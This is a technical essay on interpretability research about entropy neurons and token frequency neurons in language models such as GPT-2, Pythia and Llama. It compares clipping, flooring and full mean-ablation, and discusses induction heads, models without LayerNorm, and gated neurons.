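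Some neurons in Pythia 410M had a substantial share through the frequency direction. Ablating them changed the KL divergence between the token frequencies and the model's output about as much as ablating some of the entropy neurons did. Results were similar in Pythia 1B, with shares of up to about 0.6. GPT-2 Small also had neurons with shares of about 0.6, but its entropy neurons had a much larger effect on the divergence. Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small also had neurons with clearly negative shares, meaning that their push along the frequency direction counteracts their other effects. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, so the token frequencies for GPT-2 Small came from 500 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public imitation of that text.

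Used alone, this test can misclassify rescaling as a frequency effect. In the opening example, holding the frequency direction fixed also cancelled the rescaling, because the logits of A, B and C happened to line up exactly with their frequencies. In real models the alignment is only partial, so the same thing happens to a lesser degree. If ablation only multiplies the logits by β, the correction removes (β − 1) times their projection on v, and that part is wrongly counted as a frequency effect. It is cleaner to freeze the normalisation scale first and then hold the frequency direction fixed in the resulting logits. Whatever the second step removes is harder to attribute to the normalisation.

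More recent work found the frequency direction inside the residual stream. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, looked for a single vector d such that W·d approximates the log frequency of every token. An ordinary least-squares fit on the unembedding found a good one in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models. The normalised residual stream y, which the unembedding reads, then splits into two perpendicular parts:

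y = λd + y_context, where λ = (d · y) / ‖d‖²

The token frequencies enter the prediction at full strength when λ = 1 and not at all when λ = 0. One experiment tested whether λ has a causal effect by setting it to a series of values between −0.5 and 1.5 in Llama-3.2-3B, at one position in each of 200 Wikipedia passages. Higher values moved the prediction steadily closer to the token frequencies. Changes of the same size in random directions made almost no difference.

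Liu and colleagues argue that token frequency neurons are just one way of writing to d, and that any component affects the model's reliance on frequencies to exactly the extent that it writes along d. This suggests that a clipping experiment should also measure how λ changes compared with the rest of what the unembedding reads. A pure rescaling multiplies both by the same factor, whereas a neuron that writes only along d changes only λ.

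"Exactly" is too strong, because the unembedding does not preserve angles. A vector at right angles to d can still change the logits along v, so holding λ fixed is a different test from holding the projection on v fixed, and the two can give different shares for the same neuron.

The tokens a neuron promotes or suppresses can also be a misleading guide to its overall effect. Neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M moves the output towards the token frequencies when it fires, yet its output weights suppress common tokens and promote rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model already overpredicts common tokens, so suppressing them brings the output closer to the true frequencies. In Llama-3.2-3B, λ averaged only 0.46 before the intervention, and raising it had the expected effect. The two results are compatible if Pythia 410M starts out giving the frequencies too much weight. The sign of the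 projection is therefore no substitute for measuring the divergence before and after clipping.

### Models without LayerNorm

Freezing the scale is a calculation on a model whose scale normally varies. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* provides a more independent test, using GPT-2 models retrained to work with a fixed scale. The researchers replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a constant, its average over a batch of text. They changed one LayerNorm at a time and trained the model further between changes. Making all the replacements at once ruins the model. As a control, they gave another copy of each model the same amount of further training but kept its LayerNorm.

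In GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons (23.1083, 23.1108 and 23.3144) were the strongest entropy neurons in the original model, the control and the model without LayerNorm, as ranked by weight norm divided by LogitVar. Fixing each neuron at its mean clearly changed the loss in the original model, changed it less in the control, and had almost no effect in the model without LayerNorm. The pattern was the same in GPT-2 Small.

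The control matters because further training alone had weakened the neurons, possibly by leaving the null space slightly smaller. But the control and the model without LayerNorm had nearly identical null spaces, and their neurons aligned with those spaces in nearly the same way. The remaining difference between the two models is therefore hard to attribute to the neurons' weights and more likely comes from the normalisation.

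The result was partly guaranteed, because with a fixed scale, a vector that the unembedding ignores cannot affect the logits. The experiment also shows that the neurons kept writing to ignored directions after retraining, and that so little leaked into the logits that ablation made no visible difference. It covers only GPT-2, where the frozen-scale test had already given a high share. The same experiment on Pythia or Gemma would be more informative, since most of the effect there should survive.

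It also shows that the weights alone establish little about what a neuron does. The three neurons kept the large norm and low LogitVar of entropy neurons in a model where they do nothing. This bears on *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), which investigated why base models differ in confidence from versions with further training, such as instruction tuning. It selected ten entropy neurons per model by weight norm and LogitVar, found that the selections largely overlapped, and took this to suggest that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference. But two models with identical output weights can activate those neurons to different degrees. Comparing the activations, or clipping the neurons in both models, would be a better test.

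If entropy neurons restrain confidence through the normalisation, removing the normalisation should make a model overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, removing LayerNorm lowered average entropy by 0.33 and nearly doubled calibration error, as predicted. The three neurons account for only part of the fall in entropy, because ablating them in the original model lowered it by only about 0.09. Weaker entropy neurons or the further training may account for some of the rest.

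A comparison in GPT-2 Small supports the same conclusion. Ablating the top three neurons in the control lowered its average entropy to about 2.785, the same as in the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06, roughly the same gap as without ablation. The model without LayerNorm has a higher loss at equal entropy, so it is more overconfident. Ablating these neurons reproduces its average entropy but not its errors, so something else must be making its predictions worse. The paper suggests that attention and MLP blocks may work less well when the size of the residual stream is no longer controlled. The retraining also penalised differences in the stream's standard deviation between positions, so removing LayerNorm was not the only change.

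GPT-2 XL fits the pattern least well. Its average entropy was 2.396 in the original, 2.358 in the control and 2.381 without LayerNorm, so the model without LayerNorm was less confident than the control. Its calibration error was only slightly higher than the control's, at 0.025 compared with 0.022. Ablating the top three neurons in the original XL model also had the opposite effect from ablating them in the smaller models. The paper describes this as confidence increasing "rather than" decreasing, but ablation increased confidence in GPT-2 Medium too, so the paper presumably means that entropy rose in XL. Ablating a neuron that cancels part of the existing stream would have that effect, though the paper does not test this explanation.

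The 2026 conference version, retitled *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, limits its conclusion about LayerNorm to the GPT-2 models it tested. In the accompanying slides, Baroni, Khara and colleagues still list the cause of the overconfidence as an open question.

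## The main worked case: neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small

Neuron 11.2378 writes almost entirely to directions that GPT-2 Small's unembedding maps to nearly zero, so it can change the model's confidence without favouring particular tokens. Stolfo and colleagues clipped it on ordinary web text and on two kinds of repeated text to find out when and how strongly it does this.

### Ordinary web text

On C4 text, they clipped the neuron to its mean and plotted the change in loss at each token against the initial loss. They coloured each point by the reciprocal rank of the correct token, which is 1 if the model ranked that token first, 1/2 if second, and so on. Clipping slightly lowered the loss where the model was right. Where the model was confidently wrong, the loss was already high and clipping raised it further. The neuron's above-average firing therefore flattens GPT-2 Small's predictions on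 real text, although any other source of flattening would produce the same pattern.

In one C4 passage, the model reads the token "Mes" and confidently predicts "otherapy", which would make "Mesotherapy", but a different token comes next. Neuron 11.2378 fires at "Mes" and spreads some of the probability of "otherapy" over the alternatives, including the token that actually follows. This prevents a spike in the loss, although the neuron does not specifically promote the correct token.

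A single example can't show whether the neuron fires more when the model is about to be wrong. To test this, an experimenter could remove the neuron's excess activation, max(a − μ, 0), and group tokens by the entropy of the resulting prediction, then compare the average excess at right and wrong predictions within each group. If the averages are the same, the neuron probably responds to the model's confidence or to the kind of text. If the average is higher at wrong predictions, the neuron's activation carries some information about errors that the rest of the output lacks.

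The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B, 31.3228, behaves like 11.2378. Clipping it lowered entropy significantly, reduced the loss on correct predictions and raised it on incorrect ones. The effect therefore also occurs in a different model family, in a model with more than fifty times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small. However, LLaMA's neurons are gated and can be strongly negative, so the result covers only the neuron's higher activations.

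### Passages that repeat

Neuron 11.2378 has its largest effect during induction, when the model detects repeated text and predicts its continuation from the earlier copy. Stolfo and colleagues duplicated 100-token passages and found that GPT-2 Small's loss and entropy were much lower on the second pass, because the model could copy from the first. The neuron's activation also rose on the second pass. Clipping it to its first-pass mean reduced entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the confidence that the model gains from copying.

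The paper gives the number of these sequences as 100 in the main text and 500 in the appendix on experimental details. The difference does not affect the direction of the result, but the error bands, which show the standard error, would be about 2.2 times narrower with 500 sequences than with 100. Anyone repeating the experiment should report which number they used.

The 70% is a maximum, so the average reduction may be much smaller. A modest change in the logits can also produce a large percentage reduction. Suppose the model gives the copied token a probability of 0.95 and spreads the other 0.05 evenly over 1,000 tokens. The table shows what happens if clipping multiplies all the logits by 1.14.

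| | Before clipping | After clipping | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the copied token | 0.950 | 0.987 | +0.037 |
| Entropy | 0.54 | 0.16 | −0.38 |
| Loss if the copied token comes next | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Loss if one of the others comes next | 9.90 | 11.24 | +1.34 |

Entropy falls by about 70%, but the loss hardly changes, because the copied token is always correct on an exact repeat. Once the model has recognised the repetition, the neuron's extra entropy therefore raises the loss slightly at almost every token, and the copying errors it would protect against never occur. Stolfo and colleagues interpret 11.2378 as counteracting overconfidence during induction. Their artificial passages show that the neuron lowers confidence, but they are a poor test of whether the model would otherwise be overconfident, because a model that copies an exact repeat can hardly be too confident.

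Repeats in natural text do end, and the token after the second occurrence may differ from the token after the first. For this setting, the researchers selected 1,000 C4 sequences in which a string of six tokens occurs twice. To remove trivial cases, they excluded strings that contained the same token more than once. They clipped the neurons to their activation on random text. Neuron 11.2378 again had the largest effect, and clipping it lowered entropy by up to 20%. (The caption to the plot of loss changes names neuron 11.2389, which is probably a misprint for 11.2378.)

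The fall from 70% to 20% has several possible causes. The neuron's activation rose less in the natural passages. Most entropy neurons become more active as a repeat goes on, so six tokens may be too few for 11.2378 to reach the level it reaches over 100. The reference mean also differed. Cutting the artificial repeats to six tokens and clipping to the same mean in both settings could separate these causes. The last token of the repeated string is the most useful position for testing the hedging interpretation, because copying is most likely to fail there. If the neuron hedges, clipping should raise the loss at that position in the sequences that continue differently the second time.

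### Entropy neurons with other effects

The induction experiments covered six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, selected for their large output weights and small direct effect on the logits, but they behaved differently from one another during repetition.

| Neuron | Activation during a long repeat | Effect of clipping on entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2378 | Rises to about 9 | Falls by up to 70% |
| 11.2870 | High on the first few tokens, then falls | Falls |
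| 11.584 | Rises | Rises slightly |
| 11.2123 | Rises | Rises slightly |

Neuron 11.2870 raises entropy at the start of a repeat. Stolfo and colleagues suggest a reason, using the example of a text that contains "Mr. Smith" and later another "Mr.". The model should not predict "Smith" too confidently, because the text may be about to introduce someone else. After 20 matching tokens, coincidence is much less likely, so higher confidence is more justified. The strings in the natural passages are only six tokens long, so 11.2870 stays active throughout them, which makes it look more important there than in the long artificial repeats.

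Clipping 11.584 or 11.2123 slightly raised entropy, so the extra firing of these neurons makes the model more confident. Gurnee and colleagues call neurons with this effect "anti-entropy neurons" and identified them by artificially raising their activation. The statement in the clipping paper's introduction that entropy neurons increase entropy is therefore true of 11.2378 but not of all neurons in its class.

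One possible explanation is that 11.584 and 11.2123 partly cancel what 11.2378 writes. Suppose the rest of the residual stream has length 10, and 11.2378 adds 7.5 at right angles to it. If another neuron contributes 1 in the direction opposite to 11.2378, the total length is 11.93. Removing that neuron lengthens the stream to 12.5 and shrinks the logits by 4.6%, which raises entropy. If 11.2378 is clipped first, so that it contributes only 1.5, removing the other neuron shrinks the logits by 1.0%. An experimenter could test this by clipping 11.584 twice, once with 11.2378 intact and once with 11.2378 also clipped. If 11.584 works by cancellation, its effect should nearly disappear in the second case.

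### From induction heads to neuron 11.2378

The clipping results show that 11.2378 raises entropy during repetition, but they do not show what makes the neuron fire then. Induction heads are the obvious candidates. An attention head is a unit in an attention block that gathers information from chosen earlier tokens. When the current token has occurred before, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time, which helps the model predict that token again.

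Stolfo and colleagues scored GPT-2 Small's heads on 1,024 sequences of repeated random tokens by how strongly each head attended to the token it should copy. The three highest-scoring heads were L5H1 (head 1 in layer 5), L5H5 and L6H9. They disabled these heads by making them attend only to the first token of the sequence, as the heads usually do when inactive. For comparison, they did the same to six other heads in layers 5 and 6 that also attended mostly to the first token but showed little sign of induction.

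Disabling L5H1 lowered the average activation of 11.2378 on the second pass from about 9 to about 4. Disabling L5H5 or L6H9 alone made little difference, but disabling them together with L5H1 brought the neuron close to its first-pass level. L5H1 can therefore largely make up for the loss of either of the other two induction heads, but they cannot make up for its loss. Disabling the comparison heads had little effect.

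L5H1 might pass later layers information about which token to copy, or only a signal that the text is repeating. To test this, the researchers replaced the head's output at each token of the second pass with its average over the whole second pass. This average keeps what the repeated tokens have in common and removes what is specific to each one. The activation of 11.2378 fell only from about 9 to about 8. Disabling the head removes about 5 units and averaging its output removes about 1, so roughly four fifths of the head's contribution comes from a general signal that the text is repeating.

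That signal alone is not enough to activate the neuron. When the researchers inserted the same average output during the first pass, the activation hardly changed. They suspect that later components also need a second signal, perhaps from heads that detect an earlier copy of the current token, but they did not test this.

They also calculated each earlier component's direct contribution to the neuron's input by taking the dot product of the component's normalised output with the neuron's input weights. To isolate the effect of repetition, they compared repeated passages with inputs in which an unrelated passage replaced the first 100 tokens. The MLP blocks in layers 8 to 10 and L11H8, a head in the final layer, made strong direct contributions to 11.2378. For neurons that become more active during repetition, the direct contribution of the induction heads was often negative, and repetition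 made it more negative. Yet disabling those heads lowers the neurons' activation, so the heads must raise it indirectly, through other components that reverse the sign of their influence.

L5H1 raises 11.2870's activation on the first few tokens of a repeat and lowers it afterwards. Earlier work found that L5H1 specialises in long repeats, which may be why its effect changes as the repeat gets longer.

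None of these head experiments measured entropy, so the evidence that the heads affect the output through 11.2378 comes from two separate sets of results. One experiment could test the whole path by disabling L5H1, measuring entropy, then restoring 11.2378 to its original activation with the head still disabled and measuring entropy again. The difference between the two measurements would be the part of the head's influence that passes through the neuron. Disabling L5H1 alone would not isolate that part, because the head also helps the model copy, which makes the model more confident.

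### Neuron 23.417 and its change of sign

Neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M, a token frequency neuron, appears to raise entropy on web text and lower it on repeated text.

In the main part of the paper, Stolfo and colleagues ablated the neuron on web text. For each token where the model's top prediction was correct, they plotted the changes in entropy and in the KL divergence between the token frequencies and the model's output. They concluded that the neuron's firing raises entropy and moves the output towards the token frequencies. The loss on these tokens fell after ablation, as it would if the predictions had become sharper.

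In an appendix, the researchers repeated 100 passages of 100 tokens each and followed six token frequency neurons. Four of them (23.417, 23.3412, 23.2017 and 23.87) became much more active on the second pass. Clipping 23.417, 23.3412 or 23.87 raised entropy significantly compared with clipping ten random neurons, so the extra firing of these three neurons had been lowering it. Clipping 23.417 tended to raise the loss somewhat at tokens where it was initially low and to reduce it by more at tokens where it was high. The researchers note that this is the opposite of the trend for 11.2378, but they do not discuss the conflict with their own web-text result for 23.417.

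Some of the conflict may come from the method. The appendix specifies clipped mean-ablation, but the web-text passage only mentions "ablation", shortly after a footnote that distinguishes clipping from full mean-ablation. If the researchers used full mean-ablation on web text, they raised the neuron's activation wherever it was below the mean. A fall in entropy at those tokens would mean that firing lowers entropy, whereas at tokens above the mean it would mean that firing raises entropy. The plot also shows that entropy tends to rise when the output moves closer to the token frequencies, but that relation would hold whether the neuron's firing moved the output toward those frequencies or away from them.

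If the reversal is real, the neuron's output weights may explain it. They promote rare tokens and suppress common ones, and how this changes entropy depends on which tokens already have high probability. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one common and one rare, and the neuron adds 0.5 to the rare token's logit.

| | Common token favoured | Rare token favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities without the push (common, rare) | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.80 |
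| Probabilities with the push (common, rare) | 0.71, 0.29 | 0.13, 0.87 |
| Entropy without the push | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Entropy with the push | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Effect of clipping, if it removes the push | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |

On ordinary text, the model often favours common tokens when its prediction is uncertain, so the push would usually flatten the prediction. On repeated text, the favoured token may be a rare name or technical term, while common words share most of the remaining probability. The same push would then sharpen the prediction. Copied tokens are often common too, so this may not explain the whole effect. Stolfo and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it could be tested by sorting the copied tokens by how common they are. If it is right, clipping should raise entropy mainly where the copied token is rarer than its competitors, and lower it where the copied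 token is more common.

The reversal matters for naming because a label such as "entropy-increasing neuron" suggests a fixed property. The neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, but the effect on entropy also depends on the prediction that the vector changes. A label based on one kind of text can therefore give the wrong direction of the effect on another. A safer description includes the conditions, as in "clipping 23.417 to its reference mean raises entropy on the second pass through a repeated passage."

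The label "token frequency neuron" is less vulnerable because it describes the route of the neuron's effect, not its direction. But the repetition experiment measured entropy and loss, not the divergence from the token frequencies, so we do not know whether neuron 23.417 also moves the output towards those frequencies there. Whether a neuron improves predictions is even less fixed. Gurnee and colleagues observed that activating an entropy neuron can raise or lower the loss, depending on whether the model was already underconfident or overconfident.

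### Copying from context against stored knowledge

Two later studies tested entropy neurons in larger models, but both used full mean-ablation on groups of neurons. Their results therefore cannot be attributed to above-average firing alone or to any single neuron.

Tighidet and colleagues asked whether entropy neurons suppress copying. In one of their contradictory prompts, the first sentence falsely names Google as the company behind Mac OS X Panther, and the second repeats the first but stops before the company's name. The researchers sorted the answers by whether they matched the model's stored knowledge (Apple), the context (Google), or neither. In this example, ablating 12 entropy neurons changed Phi-1.5's answer from Apple to Google.

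In every model, the ablation moved at most 1.0% of answers from one group to another. The next table gives the share of answers in each starting group that switched to the context. The control figures are averages over 100 random sets of other neurons, each the same size as the ablated set.

| Model | From stored knowledge: entropy neurons | From stored knowledge: random neurons | From neither: entropy neurons | From neither: random neurons |
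|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 0.9% | 6.2% | 0.2% |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the context in favour of stored knowledge. The table gives only limited support for the second half of that claim. In three of the five models, ablating entropy neurons caused fewer switches from stored knowledge to the context than ablating random neurons did. The clearest increases were among answers that initially matched neither source. In four models, these answers switched to the context several times as often when entropy neurons were ablated as when random neurons were.

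The neurons could still have had a large effect on confidence despite the small rates. The models always produced their most likely token, so rescaling the logits alone would not have changed any answers, however much the entropy fell. The switches therefore come from other changes the ablation made to the logits, probably in cases where two answers were nearly tied. Comparing the probabilities of the two answers before and after ablation would be more informative.

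For the same reason, these results do not directly extend those for 11.2378. A neuron that regulates confidence does not necessarily suppress copying. Clipping 11.2378 on a repeated passage sharpens the model's prediction, which raises the probability of the copied token because that token is usually already the most likely. When the model's stored answer is more likely than the one in the context, the same sharpening would raise the stored answer's probability instead.

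### Answers from retrieved documents

*INTRYGUE* (2026) examined whether induction heads and entropy neurons are also linked when a model answers questions from documents it is given. This is a useful test because these answers often copy parts of a document without repeating long passages exactly.

The researchers first measured how inactive the induction heads were during each answer, based on how concentrated their attention was on a single position. The heads were less active in answers that the documents did not support. This measure alone separated supported from unsupported answers with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

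They then took correct answers from CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short texts, and kept the third of the answers on which induction heads were most active. Replacing the outputs of the five strongest induction heads with their means raised the loss and the entropy more than doing this to five random heads. It also reduced the overall size of the entropy neurons' activations in all three models tested, while ablating random heads left the median almost unchanged. Directly ablating 30 entropy neurons lowered entropy, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer barely changed it.

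These results are consistent with those from GPT-2 Small, where copying makes the model confident and neuron 11.2378 partly reduces that confidence. Disabling induction heads raised entropy overall, even though it reduced the activity of neurons that raise entropy. The heads therefore increase confidence through copying more than they decrease it through the entropy neurons.

The evidence about individual neurons is weaker than in the clipping experiments. The researchers selected entropy neurons only by their even effect on the logits, and did not test how much of the effect passes through the normalisation. They also measured the size of a group's activations ignoring sign, so in models with gated MLP blocks, a smaller size could mean that positive activations fell or that negative activations moved towards zero. Only the first would count as less above-average firing.

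The practical aim of the study was to detect unsupported answers. High entropy is a common warning sign, but a correct answer copied from a document may have more entropy than it should if copying also activates entropy neurons. The researchers multiplied entropy by a measure of how inactive the induction heads are, which lowers the warning score when the heads are active. For Mistral-7B on questions from MS MARCO, a collection of web search queries, this raised the AUROC from 0.67 for maximum entropy alone to 0.77. The improvement does not show that entropy neurons caused the original problem, because induction-head activity already helps to identify supported answers. On yes-or-no questions, where the answer is rarely a copy, the adjusted score raised more false alarms than average entropy did (43% compared with 31% for Llama-3.1-8B).

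### Confidence before and after post-training

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* concludes that entropy neurons cannot explain why post-trained models differ in confidence from their base models. It relied on the overlap between the ten entropy neurons selected in each model and, unlike the other two studies, did not ablate any neurons.

| Base model | Post-trained version | Entropy neurons in common, out of 10 |
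|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruct | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised fine-tuning only | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | Instruct | 9 |
| Mistral-7B | Supervised fine-tuning only | 8 |
| Llama-2-7B | Instruct | 9 |

Post-training also barely changed the output weights of the shared neurons. The researchers divided each neuron's weight norm by the logarithm of its LogitVar and compared the size of this ratio before and after post-training. The average difference was at most 0.0017, while a typical ratio was 0.088. This is good evidence that post-training did not create a new set of entropy neurons or remove the old one.

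Post-training could change when the neurons fire even if their weights stay similar. For example, when a passage is repeated, neuron 11.2378 is much more active the second time, although its weights are the same both times.

An experimenter who clips the same neurons in a base model and its post-trained version should use the base model's mean for both, because separate means would hide a general rise or fall in activation. Llama-3.1-8B is a good candidate, since *INTRYGUE* found that ablating entropy neurons lowers entropy in its Instruct version. The gap between how much clipping lowers entropy in each version is an estimate of how much above-average firing in these neurons explains the two versions' difference in confidence, and a gap of zero means it explains none of it.

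## Activations below the mean

Clipping cannot detect anything a neuron does by staying below its mean. Suppose a final-layer neuron has an activation of 5 on eight tokens out of ten and 0 on the other two, so its mean is 4. If the model's predictions depend on the two zeros, clipping will miss this, because it lowers the 5s to 4 and leaves the zeros unchanged. The neurons that Katz and Belinkov found almost always on in GPT-2 Medium may play this kind of role, since they are rarely inactive.

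### The floor

The mirror image of clipping is the floor, which raises the activation to the mean wherever it would be lower:

a′ = max(a, μ)

In the example, the floor raises the two zeros to 4 and leaves the eight 5s alone.

Clipping and flooring together make up full mean-ablation. Of the two numbers a and μ, min(a, μ) is the smaller and max(a, μ) the larger, so they add up to a + μ. Subtracting 2a from both sides gives

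(min(a, μ) − a) + (max(a, μ) − a) = μ − a

The left side is the change from clipping plus the change from the floor, and the right side is the change from full mean-ablation. At every token, at least one term on the left is zero. Full mean-ablation is therefore the same as clipping where a is above μ and the same as the floor where a is below μ.

For a final-layer neuron, this carries over to the output. Let f(x) be any quantity computed from the prediction at one token, such as its entropy or loss, where x is the residual stream after the last layer. Replacing a by a′ changes this quantity by

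Δ = f(x + (a′ − a)w) − f(x)

In the last layer, Δ depends only on the activation at that token, so full mean-ablation has the same effect as clipping where a is above μ and the same effect as the floor where a is below it. Averaging over tokens gives

E[Δ full] = E[Δ clip] + E[Δ floor]

The identity holds even though the normalisation and the softmax are not linear, because no token receives both changes. It also holds for absolute changes, for the KL divergence from the intact prediction, and for the share of tokens where the top prediction changes. It requires the same μ and the same tokens throughout, and each average must include the tokens the intervention left unchanged. As with clipping, an experimenter can compute the floor's result from the saved per-token changes under full mean-ablation.

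### Why both halves belong in the results

The next table compares two invented neurons that both have the activations from the opening example. Each unit of neuron A's activation raises entropy by 0.05 nats at every token. Raising neuron B's activation from 0 to 4 raises entropy by 0.30 nats, but lowering it from 5 to 4 does not change entropy.

| Average change in entropy | Clip | Floor | Full mean-ablation |
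|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A, signed | −0.04 | +0.04 | 0 |
| Neuron A, absolute | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Neuron B, signed | 0 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Neuron B, absolute | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The signed average from full mean-ablation would, on its own, suggest that neuron A does not affect entropy, and clipping alone would suggest the same about neuron B. Reporting the clip and the floor separately prevents both mistakes.

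Clipping lowers the activation and the floor raises it. If raising a neuron's activation always moves entropy in the same direction, the two interventions will change entropy in opposite directions. If both change it in the same direction, the effect of raising the activation must differ between tokens above the mean and tokens below it. Measuring the two groups of tokens separately could therefore help resolve the conflicting results for neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M.

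### Earlier layers

The identity fails for neurons in earlier layers, because attention can combine a clipped activation from one token with a floored activation from another. Suppose a neuron has a mean activation of 3, and its activation is 0 at one token and 6 at the next. An attention head passes both values to a third token, where a later neuron fires if the two values differ by at least 2.

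| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Difference | Later neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0 | 6 | 6 | Fires |
| Clip | 0 | 3 | 3 | Fires |
| Floor | 3 | 6 | 3 | Fires |
| Full mean-ablation | 3 | 3 | 0 | Silent |

Neither half has any effect alone, but full mean-ablation silences the later neuron. If the later neuron needed a difference of 4, either half would silence it, and adding the two effects would count the same loss twice. So for an earlier-layer neuron, it is best to run all three interventions and report how much the full effect differs from the sum of the two half effects.

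For a single neuron, this discrepancy may often be small. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ranked GPT-2's neurons by how strongly their output weights feed into five induction heads. Mean-ablating the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons, removed 19.5% of the model's gain from induction, compared with 0.1% for random sets of the same size. Ablating the top 100 removed less than 1%. Neurons affect what attention heads pass on, but in this case the effect was spread over hundreds of them.

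### Why sign matters in gated neurons

In GPT-2, the GeLU keeps activations above about −0.17, so the floor mostly tests whether a neuron's silence matters. Most current models use gated neurons, which can also be strongly negative. The activation is a gate value times a linear value:

a = φ(g) · u, where g = w_gate · x and u = w_in · x

In Llama and Mistral models, φ is the SiLU (also called Swish), φ(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)). Gemma models use a GeLU. The linear value u does not pass through any nonlinearity, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) specifies for Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9b. The number to clip or floor is the whole product φ(g)u.

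Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe how the activation gets its sign. When g is large and positive, the activation is strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on the sign of u, so the neuron can add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another. When g is slightly negative, φ(g) is slightly negative too, so the activation has the opposite sign to u.

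For some neurons, positive and negative activations serve the same function. Gerstner and Schütze classified neurons in 12 models by the angles between their input and output weight vectors. In what they call a conditional enrichment neuron, the output weights point roughly along w_in, and the gate weights are at right angles to both. While its gate is open, the neuron adds to the w_in direction if that direction is present and subtracts from it if the opposite is present, so it strengthens either one. If the neuron's mean activation is near zero, clipping would remove only the addition.

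Other neurons activate positively on one kind of text and negatively on unrelated text. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a neuron whose activation is +2.76 on code containing comparison and minus signs, and −4.53 on a sentence that begins "Still, it wasn't until 1817". Clipping would test the neuron's response to the code but leave its stronger response to the sentence unchanged.

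There is a geometric reason to expect this. For a large positive g, φ(g) is close to g, so the activation is approximately

gu = ¼[(u + g)² − (u − g)²]

A gated neuron's activation is strongly positive when the input lies along w_in + w_gate and strongly negative when it lies along w_gate − w_in. These two directions are orthogonal if w_in and w_gate have the same length. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found them approximately orthogonal and treated every gated neuron as two features, one for each sign. They also examined transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP block using a small number of active features. In Gemma 3 4B, a neuron that had matching transcoder features typically had two, one for each sign of its activation.

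Gerstner and Schütze also point out a symmetry that creates a problem for clipping. If we reverse the signs of both w_in and w_out, the neuron writes exactly the same thing to the residual stream on every input. But its activation becomes −a and its mean becomes −μ, and

min(−a, −μ) = −max(a, μ)

Clipping the reversed neuron is therefore the same intervention as flooring the original, so two models with identical outputs on every text could give completely different clipping results. Clipping alone tests only half of a gated neuron's behaviour, and an arbitrary sign determines which half.

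Clipping leaves activations below the mean unchanged, which matters particularly for entropy neurons. If a neuron writes at right angles to the rest of the residual stream, the stream's length depends on the square of the neuron's activation, so a negative activation lengthens it as much as a positive one of the same size. In the earlier example, where the stream has length 10 and the output weights have length 1.5, activations of +5 and −5 both lengthen the stream to 12.5. If the neuron's mean is zero, clipping brings the length back to 10 only where the activation is +5, and a floor at the mean does so only where it is −5. Both would lower entropy. The clipping result for neuron 31.3228 in LLaMA2 7B may therefore understate how much that neuron raises entropy.

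### Cutting the gate instead of the activation

Several studies have removed one side of a gated neuron by changing φ(g) or g rather than the whole product. The result can differ considerably from clipping. The next table shows four invented cases with a mean of 0. Its last two columns show the results of setting negative gate values to zero and of capping φ(g) at 0.62.

| Gate input g | Linear value u | Activation | Clip | Floor | Negative gates zeroed | Gate capped |
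|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11.8 | 0 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 1.9 |
| 4 | −3 | −11.8 | −11.8 | 0 | −11.8 | −1.9 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Zeroing negative gates removes small activations of both signs, and capping the gate shrinks large activations of both signs, so neither intervention isolates the activations on one side of the mean.

In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) replaced the gate value g with max(g, 0), which sets negative values to zero, in selected neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. They chose the 1% of neurons in each layer whose gate inputs were furthest from a normal distribution, called Wasserstein neurons after the distance used to measure this. For comparison, they made the same change to a random 1% of neurons and, separately, to the neurons with the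 most nearly normal gate inputs. In the second comparison, they changed enough neurons (20% to 50% of each layer) to raise perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, by the same amount as changing the Wasserstein neurons did.

The next table shows accuracy on Targeted Syntactic Evaluation, which tests whether the model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Random guessing would score 50%.

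| Model | Intact | 1% Wasserstein neurons | Same perplexity, other neurons | 1% random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 55.2% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 84.6% | 54.6% | 87.2% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.8% | 78.6% | 82.4% | 84.7% |

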